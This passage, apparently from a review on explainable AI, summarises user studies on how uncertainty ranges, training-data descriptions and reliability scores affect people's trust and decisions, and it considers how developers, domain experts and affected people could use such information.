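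The reason for a model's uncertainty matters mainly when the reader knows something the model doesn't. Patient C's doctor may know how the marker behaves in young women, but she can't know how the toss-up for patient B will turn out. An experiment with experts who know things the model doesn't would be a better test of whether distinguishing these two kinds of uncertainty is useful.

When people saw a predicted price range, they changed their first guess less if it fell inside the range. A wider range is more likely to contain the guess, so a very uncertain prediction can look like agreement with it. For example, a range from $100,000 to $700,000 would include almost any reasonable guess.

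Holstein and colleagues also gave every participant a tutorial and excluded anyone who twice failed a test of the concepts. A doctor or loan applicant would probably get neither the tutorial nor the test. The experiments didn't measure whether the final estimates were more accurate, and participants never learned which homes were missing from the data.

### Descriptions of the training data

Other studies tell users about the training data but not about the uncertainty of individual predictions. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) showed 27 people how developers had collected the data for four imagined systems, who was in the data and what problems it had. The data for bail decisions and facial expressions had obvious flaws, such as small samples and unbalanced groups, while the data for university admissions and speech recognition was fairly balanced.

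Median trust was 31.0 for the balanced data and 26.5 for the flawed data, on a scale from 6 to 42. Perceived fairness was 22.5 and 17.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. This suggests that people notice flaws in the data, but the flawed data always came with the same two systems, so some of the difference may come from distrust of automated bail decisions. Every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations raised or lowered trust. In interviews, 22 participants said the explanation's content affected their trust, while the other five trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed.

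In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024), 39 people read about an automated hiring system's training data, as either a story or a set of questions and answers, and then criticised the system. The format affected how accurate their criticisms were. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared summarised and detailed explanations among 32 people. The detailed versions increased trust, perceived fairness and perceived understanding, but took more mental effort. In their paper on pitfalls, Anik and Bunt warn that such readers may overestimate how much they understand. None of the participants had to make a decision with real consequences.

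In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 predictions about skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a map of the important pixels and a reliability score. The reliability score measured how familiar the image was by comparing it with its neighbours in the training data, so a low score meant that the image was unlike the training images. An image might have a cancer score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of 11, much like patient C's case, where the prediction was confident but data was missing.

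Every participant saw the reliability score, so the study doesn't show whether the score helped. Participants received different introductions, and only one version reliably affected how closely their ratings of individual predictions matched the system's performance. That version included examples in which a small rotation or blur changed the prediction a lot. This is a warning about unstable predictions, which can occur even with plenty of data. Participants didn't get steadily better at judging the system over the 15 cases, and they had trouble separating their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy.

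None of these studies combines a message that names the data missing for one prediction, a control group that doesn't see the message, and a measure of whether people make better decisions.

### What different readers can do

Even an uncertainty number alone can help developers, because they see many cases. If 300 of the 500 patients with the highest uncertainty in a month are under 50, the clinic's developer can spot the pattern without a message pointing it out, and look for records of younger women. This could improve on current practice, since *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) found that developers rely mainly on their own experience to select training data.

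Domain experts know more about each case, though they see fewer of them. In an example from the blood-cell paper, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man, and smoking accounted for about half of the uncertainty. An oncologist pointed out that the model needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. In the nurse study, one planner said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule extra staff, which doesn't require fixing the forecast.

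*EXMOS* (2024) let healthcare experts adjust a model's training data and see the effects. In interviews, they said information about data quality helped them understand changes in the system, and disclosing problems with the data increased their trust. This extra trust is reasonable if they have just fixed those problems, but a doctor who can only read about patient C's missing records should not trust the prediction more just because the clinic disclosed them.

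Information about training data can give people affected by a decision a reason to question it. A participant in Anik and Bunt's 2021 study imagined an Indian student who is rejected by a university and finds that only 1 percent of the training data came from Indians. The student would have a reason to ask for a human review, but the percentage wouldn't prove that the model lacked data, because 1 percent of a million records is 10,000, which might be enough.

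A machine-learning expert in the same project worried that listing a dataset's problems would make people complain whether or not the system was fair. Some complaints would be mistaken. But if the bank tells the applicant who earns $400,000 that its records stop at $80,000, she can ask a loan officer to look at her tax returns and savings instead. This can help only if the loan officer has the authority to overrule the model.
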